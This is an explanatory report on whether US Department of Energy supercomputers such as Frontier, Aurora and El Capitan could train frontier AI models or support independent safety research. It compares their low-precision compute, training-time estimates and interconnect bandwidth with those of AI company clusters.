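# Can government scientific supercomputers do frontier-scale AI model training and safety research?

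## What is a government scientific supercomputer, and what does training a frontier model involve?

A supercomputer is a set of thousands of servers connected by a network fast enough to let them work on one problem together. Governments own many of the largest, and their scientists use them mainly to simulate how physical systems, such as the atmosphere or a jet engine, change over time. AI companies use much the same kind of hardware to train large language models. A government might want to use its supercomputers to train a model as capable as those of the companies, or only to study the safety of such models without depending on the companies. In the United States, both aims mainly involve the Department of Energy (DOE), whose laboratories house the country's fastest public supercomputers.

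### Who owns the machines and who may use them

DOE runs two "leadership computing facilities", one at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, whose main machine is Frontier, and one at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, whose main machine is Aurora. A 2004 law, since amended, sets their purpose. The U.S. Code's *Department of Energy high-end computing research and development program* directs the Secretary of Energy to deploy high-end computers "for advanced scientific and engineering applications" and to open the leadership systems to researchers from American industry, universities, national laboratories and other federal agencies through competitive, merit-based review. According to DOE Office of Science's *Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF)*, teams at Oak Ridge have simulated the Earth's atmosphere at a grid spacing of about a kilometre, an aircraft engine too large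 for NASA's biggest wind tunnel, and a system of nearly half a trillion atoms.

Researchers compete for time on these machines, mostly through INCITE, a yearly DOE competition that awards up to 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora. Universities, companies and government laboratories can apply from inside or outside the United States. Peer reviewers judge the science, and staff at the two facilities judge whether the team's software can use the machine well. A winning team receives an allocation of machine time, which it uses by submitting jobs to a queue. Companies may keep their results proprietary if they pay the full cost. INCITE welcomes AI projects, so a team could ask for time to train a language model, but it would have to persuade the reviewers that the project would answer an important scientific or technical question.

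Two other important DOE machines are outside the leadership facilities. Perlmutter, at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California, serves a much broader group of users, with more than 11,000 scientists and 800 projects a year according to Berkeley Lab. NERSC requires every proposal to support the mission of DOE's Office of Science. El Capitan, the country's fastest government computer, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also in California. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the DOE branch responsible for nuclear weapons. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, and NNSA (2024) describes El Capitan as the latest product of the effort to check by simulation what test explosions used to show. Its work is classified, so most outside scientists cannot use it. Axios' *Up close with the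 world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reports that a smaller companion system, Tuolumne, runs the unclassified jobs.

### Nodes, GPUs, memory and the interconnect

Each server in a supercomputer is called a node. In DOE's large machines, a node holds four to eight GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that now do most of the arithmetic. Jack Dongarra's *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory* (2026) attributes more than 99 percent of El Capitan's speed to its GPUs. Each GPU has its own memory and computes quickly only on data stored there. The network between nodes is called the interconnect. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan all use Slingshot-11, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Data move fastest between a GPU and its own memory, more slowly between GPUs in the same node, and most slowly between nodes. Moving data also uses more energy than the arithmetic does, according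 to *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* by Dongarra, Reed and Gannon.

These distances matter for AI because the models are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up two terabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H200, a GPU that many AI companies use, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a node with eight of them holds about 1.1 terabytes. The model does not fit on one node, even before training adds its own working data, which can take several times more room than the parameters. Engineers have to split the model across nodes, so the calculation depends on the interconnect.

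### Number formats

Computers store decimal numbers in formats of different lengths. FP64 uses 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the fraction. The exponent sets how large or small a number can be, and the fraction sets how precise it is. FP64 gives about 16 significant decimal digits. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, which give about three digits. FP8 has two or three fraction bits, which give one digit at best. Shorter numbers take less memory and less network traffic, and a chip can process more of them per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so a speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format.

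Simulation has long relied on FP64. A simulation may take millions of small time steps, each starting from the result of the last, and rounding errors can accumulate or swamp a small difference between two large numbers. Training can use much less precise arithmetic. At each step, the program uses a sample of text to estimate how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors. These estimates, called gradients, are already noisy because the sample is a tiny part of all the text, so some rounding error does little further harm. According to Dongarra, training can also mix formats because the model's parameters and intermediate results need precision, while the gradients need a wide range, which is why FP8 comes in two layouts.

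Chip makers have followed the larger market. Dongarra and his co-authors report that Nvidia's 2022 generation of GPUs does at most 67 trillion FP64 operations a second and 989 trillion in FP16, about 15 times as many. For the 2026 generation, the figures are 33 trillion and 4,000 trillion, about 120 times as many.

Researchers disagree about how much this hurts simulation. *What Bloats Your Floats?* (2026) attributes the reliance on FP64 largely to habit and a lack of tools, since physicists cannot easily check that a code with millions of lines stays correct at lower precision. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) goes further and argues that chips do not need native FP64 hardware. Software can cut each long number into slices, multiply the slices on the fast low-precision units and add up the products, a method called the Ozaki scheme. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation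 on HPC Systems* (2026) responds with measurements on eleven scientific applications and benchmarks. The method suits the multiplication of dense matrices (tables of numbers with few zeros), but most other FP64 work does not take that form. If emulation works well enough, governments can buy AI chips for both simulation and AI. Otherwise, a machine that is good at one will be mediocre at the other.

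The GPUs in existing machines have both FP64 units and the low-precision matrix units that AI training needs. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* points out that the low-precision units sit idle during a pure FP64 simulation. Although DOE bought Frontier and its sibling machines for simulation, they therefore also contain a good deal of AI hardware.

### One simulation job and one training job

A program that simulates the atmosphere, for example, divides the air into a grid of boxes and gives each GPU a block of them. At every time step, the GPU updates each box from the boxes around it. Most boxes don't directly affect each other, so the equations form a sparse matrix, one that is nearly all zeros. The GPU spends much of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory, which makes the calculation slow. According to Dongarra's figures, El Capitan reaches 17.4 petaflop/s (17.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s)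 on HPCG, a test that imitates such work. That is 0.6 percent of its theoretical peak.

In a training job, the GPUs take in batches of text, predict each next word or piece of a word, compare the prediction with the real text, compute the gradients and adjust the parameters. They repeat these steps up to millions of times. Nearly all of this computation is multiplication of dense matrices, which GPUs do best.

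Over the network, a GPU in the atmosphere job mostly swaps the edges of its block with the few GPUs that hold the neighbouring blocks. Now and then all of them combine a few numbers, for instance to agree on the length of the next time step. A training job sends far more. Engineers divide the work in three ways at once, which *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026) sets out:

- *Tensor parallelism* cuts each layer of the model across the GPUs of one node, which must add up their partial results at every layer.
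- *Pipeline parallelism* puts different layers on different nodes, and each node passes its output to the next.
- *Data parallelism* makes many copies of the whole arrangement and gives each copy different text. At the end of every step the copies must average their gradients.

The averaging uses an operation called all-reduce, in which every GPU starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. In the common ring method, the GPUs form a circle. Each one passes a piece of its list to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the piece on, and a second trip round the circle distributes the totals. With *N* GPUs, each one sends about 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the length of the list, so the traffic per GPU hardly grows as more GPUs are added. Other methods are designed around the slower links between nodes. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed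 Infrastructures* (2024) describes one that adds up the lists inside each node, then across nodes, and then copies the total to every GPU in the node. In the usual form of training, no copy of the model can start its next step until the averaging is over, so one slow GPU delays thousands of others and one failed GPU can stop the whole job.

Simulations and training also use disks differently. According to *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), simulations write very large arrays in long streams, while training reads many small samples in random order. Training must also save its state from time to time so that it can restart after a failure. An exact restart needs the parameters, the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the schedule for the size of each adjustment, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data.

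### The stages of making a model

Training in this sense is one stage among several, and the stages differ in how much they need a single large machine.

| Stage | What happens | What computing it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Programs collect text, discard duplicates and junk, and cut the rest into tokens (words or pieces of words) | Many independent jobs, mostly on ordinary processors |
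| Pretraining | The model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens | One large machine with a fast interconnect, for weeks or months |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning shape how the model behaves | A mixture of small jobs and connected groups of nodes |
| Evaluation | Researchers run the model on tests | Many small jobs, each with enough GPUs to hold one copy of the model |
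| Serving | The model answers its users | Many separate copies, running around the clock |

Pretraining is hard to split into independent jobs because each parameter update starts from the result of all the earlier ones. If ten thousand GPUs worked separately, they would produce ten thousand weak models, and nobody knows how to combine those into a strong one.

In post-training with reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make answers with high grades more likely. Writing and grading the answers takes much of the computing, and this work is easy to split up because each copy of the model can work alone. The adjustment still needs a connected group of nodes large enough to hold the model and its gradients. Serving a model to users doesn't need a large connected machine, but it is poorly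 suited to a job queue because users expect immediate answers. Argonne has set up a standing service to deal with this. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* describes an "inference service" that lets researchers query a range of language models on the laboratory's own systems.

The meaning of almost every claim about pretraining on public supercomputers depends on whether it describes a demonstration run or a completed run. In a *demonstration run*, engineers measure speed by running the training program on thousands of GPUs for minutes or hours and recording how many tokens it processes or FLOP it performs per second. A *completed run* produces a finished model that others can test. An hour on a whole machine does about one two-thousandth of the work of a three-month run on it. A demonstration can show that the software runs at that scale and that the network keeps up for an hour, but not whether the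 machine would run reliably for three months, whether its managers would allocate that much time, or whether the model would be any good.

### Why the TOP500 rank is a poor guide

Press reports usually describe these machines by their place on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. The rank depends on a single test, High Performance Linpack, in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations in FP64. TOP500 (2026) ranked LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, first in November 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s (10^18 FLOP/s), followed by El Capitan with 1.809, Frontier with 1.353, Aurora with 1.012 and Germany's JUPITER Booster with 1.000.

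LineShine has no GPUs. It runs on Chinese-designed ordinary processors (CPUs), which puts it at a disadvantage in low-precision work. HPL-MxP, a companion test to Linpack, does most of the same calculation in low precision and then corrects the answer to FP64 accuracy. On that test, LineShine falls to fourth with 7.92 exaflop/s, behind El Capitan at 16.7, Aurora at 11.6 and Frontier at 11.4, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from recent Nvidia GPUs, is a clearer example in Dongarra's tables. It is only about a third as fast on Linpack as Finland's LUMI, a close relative of Frontier, but about 40 percent faster on the low-precision test.

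HPL-MxP is closer to AI training than Linpack is, but it is still one short calculation on one matrix. It doesn't read text from disk or run for months, as training does. Linpack has also become less representative of simulation. Dongarra, who has kept Linpack results since the 1970s, says they no longer closely track the speed of real applications.

The list is also missing most of the machines that matter for AI. Owners submit their own results, and some never do, including the national laboratories in China and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois (The Next Platform, 2025). Microsoft's Eagle is the only cluster in the top ten that belongs to a big AI or cloud company. The November list had just 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the top ten had not changed since June. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the lull to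 AI data centres, which are taking up the new hardware. Dongarra and colleagues had already written that such "AI factories" dwarf the fastest machines on the list and that the gap widens every year. Frontier, a government machine, thus ranks third in the world but is still small beside the computers that train frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their day.

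### What would count as a yes

To show that it can do frontier-scale training, a government supercomputer would have to finish pretraining a general-purpose model that is at or near the most capable of its day on completion. Training must take months, because a model that takes three years to train will be out of date when it is finished. The machine's low-precision speed, multiplied by the share of that speed the software reaches and the time available, must be at least the number of FLOP the training run requires. Public machines have produced smaller models, which are useful but don't show that frontier-scale training is possible. The answer may differ for the Frontier supercomputer and its successors, because DOE is adding machines designed for AI under the Genesis Mission, its programme to apply AI to science.

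Safety research needs a different test from training because much of it can be split into small jobs, such as running a finished model on thousands of prompts, examining its internal calculations, or fine-tuning it to see whether an unwanted behavior goes away. To pass, government scientists must be able to do this work on public machines, with models capable enough for the findings to apply to the companies' best. The company that made the model also must not decide which questions they ask, which models they examine, how much computing they get or what they publish. Even full use of the Frontier supercomputer would not be enough if companies withheld every model worth studying.

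## How much AI computing do these machines have, compared with what frontier models use?

In theory, DOE's largest machines could do the arithmetic for some recent frontier training runs in less than a year, and El Capitan could do it in a few months if it ran nothing else. These machines are far too slow for other runs. Estimates of the training compute for leading models of the past two years range from under 10^26 to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and companies rarely publish the actual figures.

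### Six machines and their peaks

The table gives peak speeds in exaflop/s. Perlmutter is much smaller than the other DOE machines. The table also includes Alps, in Switzerland, and the JUPITER Booster, in Germany, for comparison.

| Machine | GPUs | Memory per GPU | Peak FP64 | Peak FP16 | Peak FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 39,424 AMD MI250X modules | 128 GB | about 2 | 15.1 | no FP8 units |
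| Aurora | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 128 GB | about 2 | about 32 | no FP8 units |
| El Capitan | 46,080 AMD MI300A | 128 GB | 2.9 | 45.2 | 90.4 |
| Perlmutter | 7,168 Nvidia A100 | 40 or 80 GB | 0.07 | 2.2 | no FP8 units |
| Alps | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 96 GB | 0.6 | 10.6 | 21 |
| JUPITER Booster | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 96 GB | 1.2 | 24 | 47 |

Operators usually advertise the FP64 peak, so most of the FP16 and FP8 figures come from multiplying the chip maker's peak by the number of chips. AMD lists the MI250X module at 383 teraflop/s (383 × 10^12 FLOP/s) in FP16. According to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide*, Frontier has 9,856 nodes with four of these modules each, for a total of 39,424. The Next Platform gives an older count of 9,472 nodes and 37,888 modules, which many articles still use. Programs treat each module as two GPUs with 64 GB of memory each,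 so Frontier's GPU count may be given as either 39,424 or 78,848.

El Capitan's half-precision (FP16) figure is less certain. AMD rates the MI300A at 980.6 teraflop/s, which gives 45.2 exaflop/s for 46,080 chips. LLNL, the Livermore laboratory that runs the machine, lists only 18.2 exaflop/s and does not explain how it calculated that figure. El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, the low-precision test, which would be 37 percent of the higher peak or 92 percent of the lower one. Frontier reaches 75 percent of its own peak, so the comparison doesn't show which figure is right. The chip count matters much less, since LLNL's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 chips, about 3 percent fewer.

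The table estimates Aurora's FP16 speed by multiplying the machine's FP64 peak of about 2 exaflop/s by 16, Intel's ratio of FP16 to FP64 speed for the Max 1550. Multiplying Intel's peak for one chip by Aurora's 63,744 chips would give more than 50 exaflop/s in FP16, but the same method would give more than 3 in FP64, which exceeds the machine's peak. The chips presumably run below their top clock speed when the whole machine is working.

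### Why the two peaks differ so much

A circuit that multiplies two numbers combines every bit of one fraction with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length. FP64 fractions have 53 bits and FP16 fractions have 11, counting a leading bit that the format leaves implicit. An FP16 multiplier therefore takes up about a twentieth of the space of an FP64 multiplier.

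GPUs also have matrix units, which reuse each number they fetch in many multiplications. On Frontier's MI250X, the ordinary units reach 47.9 teraflop/s in FP64 and the matrix units reach 95.7. In FP16 the matrix units reach 383, eight times the ordinary FP64 speed. On the newer MI300A in El Capitan, peak FP16 speed is 16 times the ordinary FP64 speed. The MI300A can double that in FP8, which the MI250X has no hardware for. Switching from FP16 to FP8 would therefore speed up training a lot on El Capitan but not at all on Frontier.

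BF16 is a variant of FP16 that has the same length but uses more bits for the exponent and fewer for the fraction. The Oak Ridge guide recommends BF16 for machine learning because the MI250X rounds the smallest FP16 numbers to zero, which can keep some models from learning. Both formats have the same peak speed.

### How many FLOP a training run takes

Engineers estimate the arithmetic in pretraining with a simple rule:

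FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, the GPU multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, adds four more because it does two calculations of about the same size, one to find how each layer's inputs affected the error and one to find how its parameters did. The rule leaves out some work, mainly the comparisons between tokens, which add more computing when passages are long.

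Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, applied the rule to a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 10^12 × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Developers choose how much text to train on. Dash and colleagues cite studies in which models keep learning from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, so 20 trillion tokens is the low end for a model of this size. At the high end, the run would take 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on about 13 trillion tokens. The rule gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for that run, which matches the figure in the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models.

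All this holds for a *dense* model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*. Their layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Only the active parameters count in the rule. If one eighth of the trillion parameters were active, the run in the example would need 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^26, though the machine would still have to store all trillion parameters.

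Developers can use this saving to train a bigger model on more text. When the amount of text grows in proportion to the active parameters, with *r* tokens for each, the rule becomes 6 × *r* × (active parameters)^2, and the estimate is very sensitive to guesses about secret numbers. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the forum LessWrong, first guessed that some of Anthropic's Claude Opus models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's revised guess is 450 billion and 60, which gives 7 × 10^25. Both guesses look plausible from outside, but the second estimate is about a quarter of the first.

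Memory does not limit training on the big machines. Dash and colleagues count at least 14 bytes of working memory per parameter during training: six for two copies of the parameter in different formats, four for its gradient and four for the optimiser's running average. A trillion parameters therefore need at least 14 terabytes, which would fit on 28 Frontier nodes. The remaining 9,800 or so nodes can hold more copies of the model, each training on different text.

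### How long each machine would take

The calculation for Frontier runs as follows:

- 39,424 modules × 383 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 1.51 × 10^19 FLOP/s at peak
- 32 percent of that, the share that Dash and colleagues measured in a ten-step demonstration run with a trillion-parameter model, is 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 288 days

With the older count of 37,888 modules, training would take 300 days. At the same 32 percent of peak, Aurora would take about 136 days and El Capitan about 96. If El Capitan could train in FP8 at 32 percent of its FP8 peak, it would take 48 days.

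These estimates are generous. They assume that the training run has every GPU day and night, with no failures, maintenance or other users. They leave out post-training and the smaller trial runs that developers first do to choose the model's design. They also assume that 32 percent holds for the whole machine and for other manufacturers' chips, which nobody has shown.

The HPL-MxP scores give a more cautious estimate for the two newer machines, El Capitan and Aurora. Frontier's training speed in the calculation above is about 42 percent of its HPL-MxP score. If the same ratio held for the newer machines, El Capitan would need roughly 200 days and Aurora 280. The true figure for El Capitan is probably between 96 and 240 days, with the upper end based on LLNL's lower FP16 peak.

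Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months (roughly 270 days) make little economic sense. Frontier would need 288 days, slightly more than that, even if nothing went wrong.

El Capitan looks much better, but its work is classified. Its unclassified companion, Tuolumne, is a tenth of its size, with 4,608 MI300A chips according to LLNL. On the same generous assumptions, Tuolumne would take about 960 days.

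### What the companies' models take

Epoch AI estimates the training FLOP of well-known models and rates how precise each estimate is. The next table converts some of these estimates into days of training on Frontier and El Capitan, with the same assumptions as before. The Claude row uses an upper limit that Anthropic has stated. The last row is Nesov's guess about a model that does not exist yet.

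| Model | Training FLOP | Days on Frontier | Days on El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.2 × 10^25 | 53 | 18 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 91 | 30 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 150 | 51 |
| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,100 | 370 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | under 10^26 | under 240 | under 80 |
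| Anthropic's next large model (guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3,600 | 1,200 |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. Epoch AI rates its estimates for OpenAI's models as low-precision, but rates its estimate for Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, as high-precision because it could work from the training time, the hardware and xAI's own statements. It estimated the computing used for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from the model's benchmark scores. That method assumes that a model's ability is a good guide to the computing used to train it, which Anthropic disputes.

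On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing that goes into Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 under 10^26 FLOP, some of them well under it, including models that advanced the frontier. The total includes post-training, according to backslashN. At that scale, some frontier models that seemed well beyond the Frontier supercomputer's reach would take it eight months or less to train.

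However, the statement covers only most Claude models, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could both have used more than 10^26 without contradicting it. The statement also covers only one company. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though McCandlish acknowledged that it can't see their data.

As of July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest publicly known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. A run of that size would occupy Frontier for more than three years, or El Capitan for thirteen months.

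### The companies' clusters

xAI's first large cluster, Colossus in Memphis, opened in 2024 with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. At 989 teraflop/s each in FP16, they add up to 99 exaflop/s, more than six times Frontier's peak and about twice El Capitan's. At 32 percent of peak, Colossus could have finished the trillion-parameter example in about 44 days. xAI doubled the cluster the following year. The largest AI data centre in the world is now its successor, Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a data centre Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has just 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

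AI developers use their clusters to serve users and run experiments as well as to train models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A company with a cluster ten times as large as Frontier won't necessarily devote ten times as much computing to one training run, but it has room for failed runs and trial runs, and it can reassign GPUs at short notice.

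When Frontier became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2022, it could have trained GPT-4 Turbo, released the following year, in under two months by the estimates above. It would need about 23 times as long to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Frontier has added only a few hundred nodes since 2022, while the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

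DOE has bought new machines since, so a fairer comparison includes them. Only two of the four DOE machines in the first table, Frontier and Perlmutter, were running in 2022, and together they had about 17 exaflop/s of peak FP16. The four now have about 95, more than five times as much. Over the same four years, the world's total AI computing capacity grew almost 120 times, at the rate of about 3.3 times a year given in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The growth may have slowed somewhat. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Using that rate for the last two years gives total growth of about 70 times over the four years.

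Either way, the four machines' share of the world's AI computing has shrunk by a factor of between 12 and 22. This calculation leaves out Lux, Equinox and the other AI machines DOE is now adding, and it uses peak speeds throughout. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72 percent of the AI computing installed since 2022 is in the United States, so most of the growth that has outpaced DOE's has been in the same country.

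The comparison is similar in dollars. Frontier cost about $600 million. Anthropic spent less than that, $433 million, on all its computing in 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, enough to pay for Frontier about every six days. Much of that spending goes to answering customers' questions rather than to training.

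### Do better algorithms close the gap?

If a given ability takes fewer FLOP every year, a machine that is never upgraded can still train better models every year. McCandlish's statement gives this some support. He said that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms and not only from more computing, and that the amount of computing is a worse guide to progress than most people expect. He also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that laws aimed at large AI developers cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported. Frontier could do 10^25 FLOP in 24 days.

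A government team with a few months on the Frontier supercomputer could, in principle, train a model that would have been state of the art not long ago, but in practice it would also need efficient algorithms. AI companies publish only part of what they know, and Anthropic's claimed efficiency advantage over its competitors presumably comes from methods the competitors don't have. A team at Oak Ridge using published methods would need more FLOP than Anthropic to reach the same result, and nobody outside the companies can say how many more.

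The companies also have better algorithms, and they run them on larger machines. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining and before any post-training, reflects the combined effect of more computing and better methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows this loss falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A model that matched the loss of last year's best model would be good but would no longer be a frontier model.

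Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that pretraining methods have since improved enough to reach the same quality with a third of the compute, about 10^26 FLOP. That would shorten the run on Frontier from about 720 days to 240. Matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more compute. Anthropic plans to start a larger pretraining run in January 2027, which Nesov expects to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with the improved methods. Frontier would need almost ten years for that run, and El Capitan more than three.

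## Can the network between the processors keep up with a very large training run?

The training times estimated above assume that Frontier reaches 32 percent of its peak speed, as Dash and colleagues measured on about 4 percent of the machine. The share would probably be lower on the whole machine, because more GPUs have to exchange data and wait for one another. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) reached only 22 percent when they ran a language model on about two fifths of Frontier. At that speed, the trillion-parameter example would take about 420 days instead of 288. Mixture-of-experts models send much more data between GPUs, and one ran on Frontier at 5 percent of peak.

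### Spreading one model over thousands of GPUs

Dash and colleagues tested a trillion-parameter model with 128 layers on Frontier. Each Frontier node has four MI250X modules, and each half of a module counts as one GPU, so a node has eight. The researchers split every layer across the eight GPUs in a node (tensor parallelism) and gave each node two consecutive layers (pipeline parallelism). One copy of the model therefore took 64 nodes, or 512 GPUs. They ran up to six copies at the same time on different text (data parallelism).

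Tensor parallelism causes the most frequent traffic. The GPUs must combine their partial results after the attention block and again after the feed-forward block, and do the same in reverse in the backward pass. *Piper* (Dash and Wang, 2026), a later study from the same Oak Ridge group, counts four of these all-reduces per layer. The GPUs can usually do little else until they finish.

Pipeline parallelism sends less data, but it can leave GPUs idle. Engineers cut each batch of text into micro-batches, which pass from node to node like cars on an assembly line. The last node waits for the first micro-batch to arrive, and the first node runs out of work before the last micro-batch has finished. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, the idle time is about (*p* − 1)/*m* of the working time. Dash and colleagues used 64 stages and 1,600 micro-batches per step, so the idle time was only about 4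 percent of the working time. With 64 micro-batches, the nodes would have been idle for almost as long as they worked.

Data parallelism sends the gradients, once per step. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, give typical message sizes for Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with each copy spread over 32 GPUs:

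| Method | What a GPU sends | When | Size of one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Its part of a block's result | Several times per layer, for every micro-batch | 34 MB |
| Pipeline parallelism | The output of its group of layers | Once for every micro-batch | 134 MB |
| Data parallelism | Its gradients | Once per step | 4.4 GB |

The gradients are the largest single message, but tensor parallelism sends more in total. In this example a GPU holds ten layers and processes 16 micro-batches per step. With four all-reduces per layer, its tensor-parallel messages add up to about 21 GB per step, nearly five times the size of the gradients. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism on the faster links inside a node and use the slower links between nodes for the other two methods.

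The optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into parameter changes, also needs memory because it keeps running averages of past gradients for every parameter. In plain data parallelism, every copy of the model stores an identical set of these averages. A *sharded optimiser* avoids this duplication. If there are six copies, six GPUs hold the same piece of the model, and each handles one sixth of its parameters. The GPUs add up their gradients in an operation called reduce-scatter, which gives each GPU only the totals for its own sixth. Each GPU then updates those parameters and sends the new values to the other five in an all-gather. A ring all-reduce consists of the same two steps, so a sharded optimiser saves memory with almost no extra traffic.

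Some programs go further and shard the parameters too. The GPUs then have to collect each layer's parameters from one another just before using them and delete them afterwards, which adds traffic at every layer. According to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), this slowed the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, from 5,500 tokens a second to 4,267, presumably for each GPU, when its developers went from 16 nodes to 60. They recovered the speed by sharding within smaller groups of GPUs.

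### Slingshot-11 and the dragonfly layout

A Slingshot-11 link carries 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, a second in each direction. A Frontier node has four network cards, one for each MI250X module, and each card plugs into a switch. According to Raffi and colleagues, each switch on Alps has 16 ports for network cards, 31 for other switches in the same group and 17 for switches in other groups. Four nodes with four cards each fill the 16 card ports. Dash and Wang report that four nodes also share a switch on Frontier.

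Engineers call this layout a dragonfly. Every switch in a group links directly to every other switch in that group, and the groups link directly to one another. By the shortest route, a message crosses at most three links between switches: one inside its own group, one to the destination group and one inside that group. Many AI clusters instead use a fat tree, in which switches form layers and each layer has about as many links going up as coming down. A dragonfly needs fewer switches and fewer long cables, so it is cheaper for a machine with thousands of nodes. But any two groups share only a few direct links, so when many GPUs in one group send data to the same other group, the data crowds those links or has to take a detour.

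Simulations suit this layout because each GPU mostly exchanges data with a few neighbours. A training job can also suit it if the nodes of one copy of the model sit close together, but on a shared machine the job queue may scatter them across many groups, among the traffic of other jobs. Raffi and colleagues measured training traffic on up to 2,400 GPUs on several European supercomputers and found that job placement and neighbouring jobs can change the speed a lot, so tests on a quiet network can be misleading. Singh and colleagues saw their speed vary from run to run on Perlmutter and Alps, even with the whole system reserved for their tests.

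### Bandwidth per GPU

The next table compares two government machines with a 63-node cluster that Lablup describes. Each node in that cluster has eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and eight 400-gigabit ports. All speeds are in one direction.

| | Frontier (MI250X half-module) | Alps (GH200) | AI cluster (B200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To GPUs in the same node | 200 GB/s to the other half of the module, 50 to 100 GB/s to the rest | 150 GB/s to each of the other three | 900 GB/s in total |
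| To other nodes | 12.5 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Peak FP16 speed | 191.5 teraflop/s | 989 teraflop/s | about 2,250 teraflop/s |
| Bandwidth to other nodes per teraflop/s | 65 MB/s | 25 MB/s | 22 MB/s |

Relative to its computing speed, Frontier has about three times as much bandwidth between nodes as the B200 cluster. A B200 has four times as much bandwidth to other nodes as a Frontier half-module, but it computes about twelve times as fast. Frontier's disadvantage is inside the node, where most pairs of half-modules exchange data at 50 to 100 GB/s, while a B200 can exchange data with its seven neighbours at 900 GB/s. Nvidia's newer GB300 NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs at the same 900 GB/s each, so engineers can split a layer across a whole rack. On Frontier, they can split a layer across at most eight half-modules without a large drop in speed.

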